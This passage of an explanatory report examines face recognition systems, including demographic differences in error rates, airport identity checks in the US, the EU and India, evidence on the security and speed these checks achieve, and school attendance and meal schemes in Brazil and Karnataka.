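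Misses involving children are also on Grother's 2026 list of the errors that remain in leading software. A child's face changes quickly, so a school photo probably goes out of date sooner than a casino's photo of a barred adult. A school could reduce the problem by taking new photos every year. There is little direct evidence about children, because the 2025 search experiment included only adults. A supplier's good result in that experiment therefore doesn't show how well its software identifies pupils.

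### Tiny rates and large ratios

Supporters of the technology argue that people make too much of these differences. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that an algorithm can be highly accurate even if its error rates differ between groups, and points out that the most accurate search algorithms of 2019 had no detectable differences. Critics reply that a person's risk of being stopped should not depend on ethnicity, and that small error rates add up when a venue scans thousands of people a day.

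For passport gates, the supporters have the stronger argument about false matches. Suppose a million travellers from each of two groups go through a gate, 1,000 in each million are impostors, and the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million for group A and one in 20,000 for group B. On average, the gate would admit 0.001 impostors from group A and 0.05 from group B. The fiftyfold ratio makes almost no practical difference here, and the impostor is the one who benefits from a false match. Differences in misses matter more at a gate, because a traveller the system misses has to wait for an officer.

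The result is different for a watchlist, and depends on how many of the people on the list belong to group B. The casino in the earlier example has 1,000 people on its list and 10,000 visitors a day. Suppose 2,000 of those visitors belong to group B, and the false match rates (FMR) are the same as at the gate, with no false matches between the groups.

| | 200 of the 1,000 on the list are from group B | 600 of the 1,000 on the list are from group B |
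|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per visit, group A | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Chance of a false alarm per visit, group B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 33 |
| False alarms per day, group A | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| False alarms per day, group B | 20 | 60 |

In the first case, group B makes up a fifth of the visitors but receives three-quarters of the false alarms. A weekly visitor from group B could expect a false alarm about once every two years, compared with once every 24 years for a weekly visitor from group A. In the second case, group B's risk is 75 times group A's, which is more than the fiftyfold difference in the software itself. A casino could unintentionally cause this by barring more people from one community.

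NIST gives much the same answer to people who asked why such small false match rates should matter. It adds that the differences mostly harm the airline at a boarding gate, but with a watchlist they harm bystanders, who may at worst be wrongly detained. A guard who checks each alert would catch some mistakes. However, Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in how well they compare faces, and that their accuracy can depend on both their own race and that of the person in the photo.

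Supporters are also right about the best algorithms, but a venue benefits only if it buys one and confirms that it works as well on its own visitors. NIST says that leading algorithms still generally make more errors on some groups than others, although some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. It advises venues that already have an uneven system to set the threshold based on the group with the most false alarms. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold by one standard deviation would cut group B's false matches from one in 740 to one in 32,000, and group A's to about one in 3.5 million. Everyone on the list would then be harder to recognise, so a casino that did this would let in more of the gamblers it had barred.

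## How face checks work at airports

An American who flies from Chicago to Frankfurt and back may go through five face checks: at the security checkpoint in Chicago, at the boarding gate, at German passport control in each direction, and on landing back in the United States. These checks differ mainly in where the comparison photo comes from. At the checkpoint it usually comes from her ID card, and at the boarding gate from US government files. In Frankfurt it comes from a record the border police created on her first visit.

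### The checkpoint device that reads an ID

The TSA's standard device is the second-generation Credential Authentication Technology unit (CAT-2), made by Idemia. The traveller puts a driving licence or passport into a reader, or presents a digital ID on a phone, and the unit checks that the document is genuine. It then looks the traveller up in Secure Flight, the TSA's passenger vetting system, to find out whether they are flying that day and what level of screening they should get, so most travellers don't need to show a boarding pass at the checkpoint.

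Inserting the document also switches on the camera, according to a DHS report quoted in *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026). The unit takes a live photo, and its software compares it with the photo on the document (one-to-one verification). The officer sees the result on a screen and decides whether to let the traveller through.

According to the TSA, if the software finds no match, the officer does the standard identity check, comparing the traveller with the document by eye. Officers do the same for travellers who decline the photo and for anyone under 18, whom the TSA says it does not photograph. Wrongful rejections could well be more common than the 0.18 to 0.77 percent that the oversight board's staff cited, because driving licence photos are often several years old and smaller than the photos in NIST's tests.

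The document check, the face check and the name check each stop a different kind of fraud. A traveller with a forged licence showing his own photo would pass the face check, so the document check has to catch him. Only the face check could catch a traveller who borrows his brother's genuine licence, because the licence would pass the document check. Neither of these two checks would stop someone who had tricked a licensing office into issuing a genuine card with his own photo and a false name.

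CAT-2 has spread quickly. In December 2024, Biometric Update reported that units with face matching were at nearly 84 airports. In *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) counted more than 2,100 of these units at more than 250 airports by April 2025. The TSA planned to reach more than 400 airports. According to an undated TSA fact sheet that van der Velde consulted in November 2026, CAT-2 is at about 350 airports. That count may include units without face matching, so the number of airports that use CAT-2 for face checks is probably between 250 and 350.

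### Touchless ID: a search without a document

TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is a separate, smaller programme that uses face recognition in place of a document. Travellers must belong to PreCheck, hold a valid passport and have a profile with a participating airline. They add their passport and PreCheck numbers to the profile and opt in. If the airport also takes part, an indicator on their mobile boarding pass lets them into a dedicated lane.

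In the lane, the passenger looks at a camera and shows no ID. The software compares her face with photos the government already holds of passengers who have opted in and are due to fly that day. Passengers need a passport to opt in, so the government has at least one good photo of each person. The search runs on Customs and Border Protection's (CBP's) Traveler Verification Service, which also matches faces at borders. If the software finds a match, the officer waves her through. If it doesn't, the officer carries out the standard check, so the TSA tells passengers to bring a physical ID anyway.

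An impostor at a CAT-2 unit has to resemble the document's owner. In the Touchless ID lane, he could get through by resembling anyone in the gallery. With 5,000 people on file and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10 million, his chance would be about one in 2,000 instead of one in 10 million. He would still be unlikely to succeed, especially since he would also need a boarding pass with the indicator on it. But his chance grows as more people enrol, and the TSA is trying to enrol more. In June, the TSA (2026) announced that travellers could also opt in through Google Wallet, the payment and ticket app on Android phones.

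The TSA started the programme in 2021 with Delta Air Lines in Atlanta, and by January 2026 it covered five airlines and 22 airports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agency then expanded it quickly, prioritising the host cities of that summer's football World Cup. The Points Guy, a travel site, reported more than 60 airports by about April, and the TSA's own page listed 65 by November. News reports sometimes give this number as the count for CAT-2 by mistake. Van der Velde found a traveller-rights guide from September 2026 that said CAT-2 was at 65 airports, a figure several times too low.

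### Checkpoint e-gates

In June 2026 three major US airports began using self-service gates for passengers with PreCheck or Touchless ID, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). In *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, Liang (2026) treats the gates as part of a broader move to digital identity that also includes wider acceptance of driving licences stored on phones.

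A gate uses much the same matching as a staffed desk, but an officer at a desk sees every traveller and may notice an impostor whom the software has matched. If a gate opens by itself when the score is high enough, officers will mostly see the travellers it has rejected. This is close to what Grother calls "lights out" identification. An impostor whom the software matches would then get the least human attention, so the TSA would have good reason to set a stricter threshold at a gate than at a desk, even though more genuine travellers would need help.

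### Boarding and arrival: the Traveler Verification Service

CBP's task differs from the TSA's because airlines send it the passenger list for each international flight in advance. CBP then gathers photos of those passengers from passports, visas and earlier border crossings, and the Traveler Verification Service converts them into templates. These templates form a small temporary gallery, much like the galleries of 420 people in NIST's simulated flights.

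At the boarding gate, a camera, usually provided by the airline or airport, photographs each passenger and sends the picture to the service, which searches the flight's gallery. If it finds a match, the passenger can board, often without showing a boarding pass. If it doesn't, the gate agent scans the boarding pass and checks the passport by hand, and can call a CBP officer if something looks wrong. The airline also tells CBP who boarded, so a failed match alone should not make it look as if a visitor never left the country.

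A false match at the gate would usually be with another passenger on the same flight. The system could then mark the wrong person as boarded, and the mistake might go unnoticed until that person reached the front of the queue. NIST's tests suggest that this should be rare, although the risk is higher for families travelling together, because relatives look alike and their photos are in the same small gallery.

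On arrival, the camera is at the CBP officer's booth, and the gallery consists of photos of passengers on incoming flights. A match brings up the traveller's record on the officer's screen, so the officer can start asking questions without first scanning the passport. If there is no match, the officer scans the passport and compares the traveller with its photo. The officer can also take a foreign visitor's fingerprints. Even after a match, the officer still has to decide whether the visitor meets the conditions for entry.

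In December 2024 CBP was using face comparison at 238 airports, according to Biometric Update. Fourteen of these were outside the United States, at sites where US officers inspect passengers before they fly. Only 49 airports had face comparison for international departures, mainly because American airports have no passport control on the way out. International and domestic passengers share the same halls, and the boarding gate is the only place where an official could confirm that a passenger is leaving. Putting cameras there requires airlines and airports to cooperate and fit them into an already tight boarding schedule.

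### The US rule on photographing non-citizens

Since 1996, Congress has wanted a record of foreign visitors' departures, chiefly to find out who overstays a visa. But until recently, the regulations allowed CBP to require biometrics on departure only in pilot programmes at a limited number of ports. They also exempted most Canadian visitors, and people under 14 or over 79.

A DHS rule in force since 26 December 2025 removed those limits. DHS may now require any non-citizen to be photographed on entering or leaving the country by air, land or sea. The rule covers tourists, permanent residents and children. US citizens may ask for a manual passport check instead.

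The rule gives CBP legal authority, but DHS estimated that it would take three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports. Until then, a Canadian visitor might find a camera at the gate in one city and only a boarding pass scanner in another. The rule doesn't apply to TSA checkpoints, so a non-citizen can decline the photo at security but may still have to accept one at the gate.

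### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for non-EU visitors on short stays. It operates at the external borders of 29 European countries. These visitors may normally stay for 90 days in any 180, and the system counts the days automatically. Border guards used to count them from the stamps.

The American landing in Frankfurt for the first time has no record in the system, so the border police create one. An officer or a self-service kiosk reads her passport, photographs her face and takes four fingerprints. Children under 12 give only a photo, and visitors who need a visa have normally given their fingerprints when applying for it. On later trips the system finds her record from the passport and compares her live face with the stored photo, which is one-to-one verification. The officer sees the result along with her earlier entries and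 exits. If the face check fails, the officer can try her fingerprints. If those fail too, or if no record matches the passport, the officer can search the whole database using fingerprints, alone or with the face. That search can reveal that a person has already registered under another name.

The EU started the system on 12 October 2025 and gave countries until 10 April 2026 to bring it to every external border crossing. They had to register about a tenth of travellers at first and 35 percent from January. While the requirement was still a tenth, ACI Europe, the trade body for European airports, reported that processing at some border controls took up to 70 percent longer and that waits had reached three hours at peak times. At the end of December, Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months. In February 2026, ACI Europe and two airline associations warned that summer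 queues could exceed four hours. They blamed a shortage of border guards, problems with the automated equipment and low use of an app that lets travellers register some details in advance. The European Commission said that countries could suspend parts of the system for up to 90 days after the April deadline, and for another 60 if necessary.

A modest delay per person is enough to cause queues this long. Suppose ten booths each take 60 seconds per traveller and 600 people arrive every hour. The booths can handle all 600, so there is almost no queue. If each check takes 70 percent longer, the booths handle only about 350 people an hour, and the queue grows by about 250 an hour. After three hours, around 740 people are waiting, and anyone joining the queue will wait about two hours.

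Enrolment seems to be the main bottleneck, and CBP largely avoids it by using photos the government already has. European border guards have to collect a new record from each first-time visitor while the queue builds up. Delays should ease as more visitors return with a record on file, but airports with many first-time tourists will benefit least.

### India's Digi Yatra

In India the passenger does most of the enrolment at home using Digi Yatra, a phone app for domestic flights that the government launched in December 2022. Its operator is a non-profit company owned by the state airports authority and several large airports. The passenger confirms her identity using Aadhaar, the national biometric ID scheme, and takes a selfie, which the app checks against her Aadhaar photo. The app keeps these credentials on her phone. Before a flight she adds her boarding pass and shares her details with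 the departure airport.

At Indian airports, guards normally check everyone's ticket and ID at the terminal door. A passenger using Digi Yatra instead scans her boarding pass at an e-gate there and looks at a camera, which confirms that she is the person who shared the pass's details. Cameras at the security check and the boarding gate can then recognise her face. If a gate fails to match her, she goes to a staffed lane and shows her ID and boarding pass. By the end of 2024 the system covered 24 airports.

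Under this design, the airport receives a passenger's face data only for flights she chooses, and the operator says airports delete it within 24 hours of departure. CBP instead builds its galleries without any action by the passenger. This allows it to identify travellers who have never heard of the system, which matters if the aim is to record every departure, but it also means that travellers can be in a gallery without knowing it.

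### Why the checkpoints do not search for terrorists' faces

According to PCLOB, US checkpoints do not search faces against the terrorist watchlist. The TSA instead checks names before travellers reach the airport. Airlines send each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex to the TSA's Secure Flight programme, which compares them with parts of the government's watchlist. Depending on the result, the airline issues an ordinary boarding pass, marks the passenger for extra screening or refuses to let them fly.

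The face check supports name vetting by helping ensure that the person who turns up is the one the TSA vetted. Otherwise, a listed man could fly on his cousin's ID. If CAT-2 rejects him, it doesn't identify him, because it has compared his face only with his cousin's photo.

A search of faces against the watchlist could identify him, and could also catch a listed person with a genuine document in a false name. It would be easiest to add to the design that Touchless ID and CBP share, in which a live photo already goes to a central service that searches it against a gallery chosen by the government. Officials could add listed people's photos to that gallery, or run the same template against a second one, and the traveller would notice no difference. CAT-2 compares a face only with the document in the reader, so the TSA would first have to send the live photo elsewhere for a search. When foreign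 visitors arrive, CBP can already compare their fingerprints with records of wanted people.

False alarms would be a serious obstacle. The TSA screens roughly 2.5 million people a day. If it searched all of them against a list of 10,000 faces, with a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10 million, each search would have a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, producing about 2,500 a day. Even if ten listed people tried to fly under other names each day, which is probably far more than really do, and the system caught nine of them, only about one alert in 280 would be correct. An FMR ten times lower would still produce 250 false alarms a day. The false alarms would also fall mostly on travellers who share the sex, age and ethnic background of the people on the list.

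## What airport face checks have achieved

US checkpoints use face matching to confirm travellers' identities, so its security value depends on how many people try to travel as someone else and how many of them it stops. Officers compared faces with documents long before the cameras arrived, so the software should be credited only with catching impostors whom an officer would have let through.

### Three kinds of traveller

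The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2025 staff report on the TSA divides travellers into three groups. Most travellers present their own genuine document. Face matching can speed them up or wrongly reject them, but checking them adds no security.

Face matching helps most against the few people who use someone else's genuine document. By itself, it does nothing against people who carry a forged document with their own photo on it, and it could make them slightly harder to catch if an officer who sees a match on the screen looks less closely at the card.

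A gallery search avoids this last weakness because it doesn't use the photo on the document. If a traveler uses an invented identity, the gallery has no photo of him, so the search should find no match and send him to an officer.

### Impostors caught at the US border

By 2025 CBP had compared the faces of 697 million travellers and found more than 2,100 impostors, or about one in 332,000. *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that the total had reached one billion travellers and that CBP was using face matching for departures at 66 airports, up from 49 in late 2024. If the rate stayed the same, CBP would have found about 3,000 impostors by then.

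Most of these impostors were caught at land crossings rather than at airports. Biometric Update's *CBP built out more face biometrics capabilities during COVID doldrums of 2020* gives an early tally of seven at airports and 285 at land crossings. Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch 'Impostors' at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* reports that when the total passed 1,000, a CBP official said the "vast majority" had been on the Mexican border, where the agency had been installing the technology at pedestrian crossings.

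The best figures for airports alone come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. DHS OIG's *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022) reports that CBP identified 39 impostors among 51.1 million arrivals between May 2019 and September 2021, or one in 1.3 million. At about the end of that period, Biometric Update's *CBP biometrics for border entry expand in Texas as imposter apprehended* gave a total of 900 impostors among nearly 100 million travellers at all kinds of crossing. Subtracting the airport figures leaves roughly 860 impostors among 49 million people who did not arrive by air, or one in 57,000. The periods don't line up exactly, but the rate at airports was evidently many times lower. The overall rate fell from about one in 111,000 in 2021 to one in 332,000 by 2025, perhaps because airports supplied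 more of the total as air travel recovered from the pandemic.

In one of the 39 airport cases, CBP caught a man with his brother's valid US passport. At least 20 of the 39 travelers were refused entry or gave up their application to enter. At least 12 turned out to be US citizens, whom CBP admitted. Six had criminal records, and prosecutors initially accepted three cases. Most of the cases look like immigration fraud or people hiding their identity for other reasons, and it is hard to tell from the list whether any of the travelers threatened an aircraft.

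The earliest of the 39 cases on the inspector general's list is dated 26 September 2020, so none comes from the first 16 months of the period, which included the busy months before the pandemic. A change in procedure or record-keeping seems a more likely explanation than a near-absence of attempts in those months. CBP did tighten its procedures at some stage. Officers can no longer override a mismatch for travellers aged 14 or over, and the system now alerts a supervisor to each such mismatch.

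### Why nobody knows the share caught

An impostor who gets through leaves a record that looks like an ordinary arrival by the passport's owner, so the 2,100 catches could be 95 percent of about 2,200 attempts or 10 percent of 21,000. A fall in the count could mean that more impostors are getting through or that the cameras have deterred them from trying.

The inspector general acknowledged that the audit did not cover people with fraudulent documents whom the system failed to flag, or impostors whom officers released after the system flagged them. The audit also left out departures because the exit programme kept no data on mismatches.

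The false match rate (FMR) is only a limited guide to how well face checks stop impostors. The suppliers' very low rates suggest that the software would stop nearly every impostor who used a stranger's passport, but real impostors can choose whose passport to use, and a brother's is much more likely to match. A more direct method is to send in testers with other people's documents. CBP did this between November 2018 and August 2019 and found that officers usually followed the procedures but did not always identify the testers, so an impostor can get through even where face matching is in use.

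### Genuine travellers stopped for each impostor

If impostors are rare, most of the people the software rejects will be genuine. The oversight board's staff gave false non-match rates (FNMR) of 0.18 to 0.77 percent for checkpoint suppliers. At those rates, if one traveller in 332,000 were an impostor, the software would wrongly reject about 600 to 2,600 genuine travellers for each impostor.

According to the airport audit, CBP officers sent about 23,000 travellers to secondary inspection, a more thorough check away from the main queue, because their faces did not match their documents. That is about 590 referrals for each of the 39 impostors, which is close to the lower end of the illustration. This is partly luck, because the referral rate, about 0.045 percent of travellers, was a quarter of the lowest rate in the illustration, and impostors were also about four times rarer.

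The second attempt probably does much to keep the referral rate low. Only travellers who fail both the gallery search and the comparison with the passport photo go to secondary inspection. *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's 2025 rule on photographing non-citizens, puts the agency's match rate at over 98 percent. A rate just above 98 percent would leave up to a million of the 51.1 million travellers unmatched, so nearly everyone who failed the first comparison must have got through without a referral.

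### What Europe's system has detected

The European Commission publishes much larger numbers for the Entry/Exit System. *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported in August that the system had registered more than 160 million entries and exits and more than 50,000 refusals of entry. The refusals included over 1,500 people the Commission considered a serious security risk.

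Most of these refusals cannot be credited to face matching. According to The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks*, the reasons for refusal include failing to justify the visit and carrying an expired document, which a border guard could notice without biometrics. Of the first 16,000 or so refusals, slightly more than 4,000 were for overstaying, according to The Local's *EU's EES biometric passport checks catch 4,000 over-stayers in first 4 months* (2026). The system detects overstays from dates, not faces. People judged to be security risks may well have been on a list under their own names.

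Identity fraud is the closest equivalent to CBP's count. In late December 2025, the Commission reported around 100 cases in 13.3 million entries and exits, or about one in 133,000, according to European Newsroom. Border guards had recorded biometrics for only 60 percent of those crossings, and if all the cases came from that 60 percent, the rate would be about one in 80,000. Both rates are higher than CBP's, but the Commission may define fraud more broadly. The system also uses fingerprints, so the share of cases found through face checks alone is unknown.

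Simply comparing a traveller's face with the passport photo would miss some of these cases. Romanian authorities found one person travelling under two identities who had already been refused entry several times. The case would probably have gone undetected without the new system, according to eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*. Both passports could carry the traveller's real photo, so only the record of an earlier trip would reveal the second identity. Agence Europe's *Three months after its launch, 'Entry/Exit System' has recorded almost 20 million* describes an Ethiopian and two Iraqis whom border guards stopped with false British refugee documents, though a careful inspection of the papers might have caught them too.

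Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that border authorities have had to switch the EES off when too many travellers arrive at once. The system then collects no biometrics and can't detect anyone, so an impostor would have a better chance of getting through at a busy time. In September, officials informally allowed nine countries to put off full biometric checks indefinitely, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

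### How well people do the same job

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), the psychologist David White and colleagues asked 30 officers who issue Australian passports to judge whether photos matched the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photos that showed somebody else and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. In a second test, they did no better than a group of students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job. White and colleagues suggested that agencies should select people who are good at the task instead of relying on training.

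In a 2018 study, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photos and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. They scored each participant by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pair of the same person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair of different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

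| Who compared the photos | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 face reviewers, trained to make quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| 13 "super-recognisers", people with unusual natural ability | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |

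In two years the software went from the students' level to slightly above the professionals', and it has improved a great deal since. The examiners also had up to three months for the 20 pairs, while a checkpoint officer has a few seconds per traveller.

Phillips and colleagues got the highest scores by averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's. The median score was 1.0, higher than for two examiners together. It is doubtful whether checkpoints get the same benefit, because the examiners judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, while a TSA officer sees the result on the screen and may go along with it.

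These studies allow a rough formula for what the software adds:

extra impostors caught = A × (h − s)

Here A is the number of people who try to use someone else's document, h is the share of them whom officers would miss on their own, and s is the share missed with the software in place. If h is 14 percent, as in the Australian study, and s is close to zero, the software catches about 14 more impostors in every 100 attempts. Nobody has measured A, but 50 attempts a year would mean seven more impostors caught, and 10,000 would mean 1,400. At an airport, h is probably higher than 14 percent, because an officer who almost never meets an impostor is likely to stop expecting one. But s is also higher than assumed here, because impostors pick people they resemble.

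### Accuracy in the field

Early airport tests gave worse results than NIST's laboratory tests. In a 2020 field test, 5.8 percent of comparisons failed and the false negative rate was 3.8 percent. The false negative rate is presumably lower because it excludes failures that the software did not cause, but it is still about five times the worst laboratory rate for checkpoint suppliers. In 2023 the software matched 99.4 percent of participants, which is within the laboratory range.

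The TSA screens about 2.5 million people a day. If all of them went through a face check, a failure rate of 3.8 percent would send about 95,000 genuine travellers a day to an officer for a manual check, and a rate of 0.6 percent would send about 15,000. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, since one test counted comparisons and the other counted people, who may have had more than one try.

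Both figures concern matches that should have succeeded, so they don't measure how often the cameras would let an impostor through, which is the error that matters for security.

### Whether the checks are faster

Gallery search has the strongest speed figures, as it can identify over 400 travellers an hour, compared with about 180 for an officer checking documents by hand. One-to-one matching is slower because the traveller still has to put a document into the reader. In the DHS tests that Nextgov reported, the CAT-2 unit took an average of 23 seconds per traveller, or about 157 an hour. This is no faster than the manual figure, though the two come from different settings.

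Failed captures also reduce the gain. The Touchless ID prototype in the same DHS tests captured a usable face only 93 percent of the time. If the other 7 percent of travelers also needed a 20-second manual check, the average time would rise to 10.4 seconds and the rate would fall to about 350 travelers an hour, still nearly twice the manual rate.

A faster identity check may only move the queue. Suppose 300 people arrive in an hour at a checkpoint with one identity desk and one X-ray lane that can screen 170 people an hour. With manual checks, 180 people get past the desk and 170 get through the X-ray, leaving 130 waiting, nearly all of them at the desk. With gallery search, all 300 get past the desk, but the X-ray still screens only 170, so the other 130 wait there instead. The last person in line reaches the departure lounge at the same time in both cases.

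The airport would gain if one fast desk could serve two lanes, or if the TSA moved spare desk officers to the X-ray machines. So the saving depends as much on staffing and floor space as on the software.

The case for faster boarding is similarly limited. CBP's contribution to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* mentions airlines that boarded an A380, the largest passenger aircraft, in 20 minutes using face matching. It doesn't give boarding times for the same flights without face matching, and passengers who pass the gate quickly may still have to wait in the aisle while others stow their bags. CBP's 2025 rule lists shorter aircraft turnaround times only as a possible benefit once the system is complete.

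The rule's cost estimates give weaker support to the speed claim than CBP's publicity does. CBP values the time saved by arriving air and sea passengers and by the agency itself at about $49 million to $54 million a year. But it lists departing air passengers among those who bear the costs, which total $119 million to $122 million a year. The net cost is about $68 million to $70 million a year between 2017 and 2029.

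CBP justifies this cost by the added security, which it "was unable to quantify". It has caught an average of roughly 300 impostors a year, so if that were the only benefit, each catch would have to be worth more than $200,000 to cover the cost. CBP expects other benefits, especially in identifying people who overstay. But it could already estimate overstays before most airports had exit cameras, and it put them at 853,955 for air and sea arrivals in the 2022 fiscal year. The exit trials documented "hundreds" of people who were in the country without having been admitted.

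### Two readings of the oversight report

The oversight board's staff concluded that face matching is very likely better than manual checks at spotting impostors, but that nobody has measured how much it contributes to security in absolute terms. This means that, in the formula above, h is probably larger than s, while A is unknown.

News coverage and campaigners emphasised different parts of that conclusion. The Washington Times (2025) described a "relatively clean bill of health" for the TSA and stressed that the software can outperform human screeners. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports*, said the report showed "little — if any — evidence" that the technology makes travel safer or more efficient.

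Venzke is right that no gain in safety has been measured, but "little if any evidence" understates the evidence that good software outperforms people. Passport officers in a controlled test accepted one in seven wrong faces, and good software does far better. The newspaper overstates the benefit, because an accurate check adds little if almost nobody is trying to get past it, and supporters have not shown that many people are. Venzke's doubt about efficiency is much better justified for CAT-2, given its timings, than for gallery search.

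The board's staff recommended that the TSA test both its officers and its software and publish the results. The TSA could estimate h − s directly by sending testers with borrowed documents through ordinary checkpoints, some with the cameras on and some with them off. Estimating A would be harder. The TSA could fully investigate the identities of randomly chosen travellers, but if impostors are as rare as CBP's figures suggest, it would have to investigate hundreds of thousands of people to find one.

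## Face recognition in schools

Schools use face recognition mainly to take attendance, charge pupils for lunch, open doors, and spot people who should not be on the site. Only the last two uses are about security, and the largest programmes are for attendance. A school that takes attendance by camera scans the same children every day, whereas an airline passenger may go through a handful of face checks a year.

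### How each use works

*Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) describes how a state school in Paraná, in southern Brazil, takes attendance. The teacher takes several photos of the room with a phone app, which sends them to a cloud server. Software from the Slovak company Innovatrics finds each face and compares it with the stored ones, and within seconds the app returns a list of names. It marks those pupils present and everyone else absent, so it may miss a pupil who is sitting behind a taller classmate or looking down at a book.

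At lunch, the pupil looks at a camera by the till, and the software searches the faces of pupils who have signed up and charges the matching account. Nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began doing this in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in schools systems deployed in Europe and the US*. The supplier, CRB Cunninghams, said that a secondary school may have about 25 minutes to serve 1,000 pupils. That would take four tills at five seconds per pupil, or seven at ten seconds. Face recognition saves time if the old system was slow, but a card or a fingerprint may be nearly as quick.

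A door system keeps an entrance locked until the camera recognises someone with permission to enter, while a watchlist system lets people walk past and alerts staff when a face matches one on the list. *AI-Powered Surveillance in Schools* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article reporting that cameras at Beverly Hills High School in California compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Panoptic's *The Delhi Govt. is using facial recognition on children in Govt. schools* reports that some government schools in Delhi have confirmed that they use face recognition with their security cameras.

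### Where schools use it

Nobody keeps a full count of these systems. In November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published a map of known cases, described in *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*. The map includes reports of face recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. In Serbia, investigators had to search procurement records to learn that schools had cameras capable of face recognition. The map probably misses many schools, because it relies on people noticing and reporting the systems.

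Brazil is one of the heaviest users of face recognition in schools. Seven of its 27 states use it, according to the research organisation InternetLab, and Paraná has put it in more than 1,700 schools since 2023. India is attempting a larger rollout.

### Karnataka: attendance and free meals

The Indian state of Karnataka plans to use an app to register over 5.2 million pupils in 52,686 institutions by face, according to South First's *Karnataka news wrap*. The app sends data to the state's existing pupil database, and officials also want to use it to monitor the delivery of free midday meals, shoes and socks.

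In June 2025 the state ruled out the plan after the education minister's remarks set off a row over privacy, Shivani (2025) reported in *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance*. On 19 July the education department nevertheless ordered schools to use the app that academic year, according to South First's *In Karnataka anganwadis, facial recognition tech is disrupting ration delivery*. In a joint statement published by Careers360, an education news site, 31 signatories called for a ban. The state launched the system in June 2026 after a trial in Gadag district, and made electronic attendance compulsory in government and government-aided schools from the 2026–27 school year, Sundararajan (2026) reported in *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges*. Privacy International still described the system as planned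 in November, so it is unclear how many schools scan their pupils.

Officials want to spare teachers the paperwork. They also want to stop schools claiming meals for absent children, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026), which reports that teachers who submit false figures will face action. The Kannada newspaper Udayavani (2026) reports that schools will scan each child three times a day.

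Three scans give the system three chances to miss a child who is present. If each scan misses such a child 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 5.9 percent

or about one school day in 17. The misses would not really be independent, because some children have a poor photo on file or sit in a badly lit classroom, so a few children would probably have most of them.

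Udayavani's *App-based attendance system for students soon?* reports that Ritesh Kumar Singh, a senior education official, said pilots of app-based attendance had shown "100% accuracy". Even a pilot with no errors would not prove that the system is 100% accurate. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n scans produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. After 3,000 scans without an error, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, there would be over 15,000 errors a day if the state scanned 5.2 million children three times each.

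A child whom the app fails to recognise may miss a meal. India's Ministry of Education told parliament in August 2025 that every eligible child is entitled to a hot meal each school day, and that it had not told states to make face recognition a condition of getting one. Privacy International nonetheless says that children in Karnataka must have their faces scanned to get lunch. If teachers can add missed children by hand, those children can still eat, but a teacher who faces punishment for inflated figures may hesitate to overrule the app.

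Face recognition can fail when the stored photo is old, and school photos go out of date sooner than photos of adults. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* describes a 26-year-old woman in Jharkhand who lost her supplementary food from a programme for mothers ten weeks after giving birth, because the software could not match her to a photo taken when she was 18.

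Errors of this kind would also make it hard to tell whether the system was reducing fraud. If the number of meals claimed fell by 5 percent after the scans began, the state might have removed invented pupils from the rolls, or the app might be failing to recognize real ones. Officials could only tell which had happened by having someone count the children at a sample of schools.

The cost is also uncertain. Sundararajan gives it as about 21.6 million rupees, while Udayavani reports a grant of 2.16 billion, 100 times as much. The first figure is about 410 rupees per institution, which might cover software for phones teachers already own. The second is about 41,000, which could buy a device. The two figures may cover different things, or one newspaper may have misplaced a decimal point.

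Officials say the app turns each image into an encrypted code that nobody can reverse-engineer, according to The Independent. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the National Academies found that software can sometimes rebuild a rough likeness of a face from its template. Encryption protects the codes from thieves who lack the key, but not from misuse by people who have it.

### West Bengal's rapid rollout

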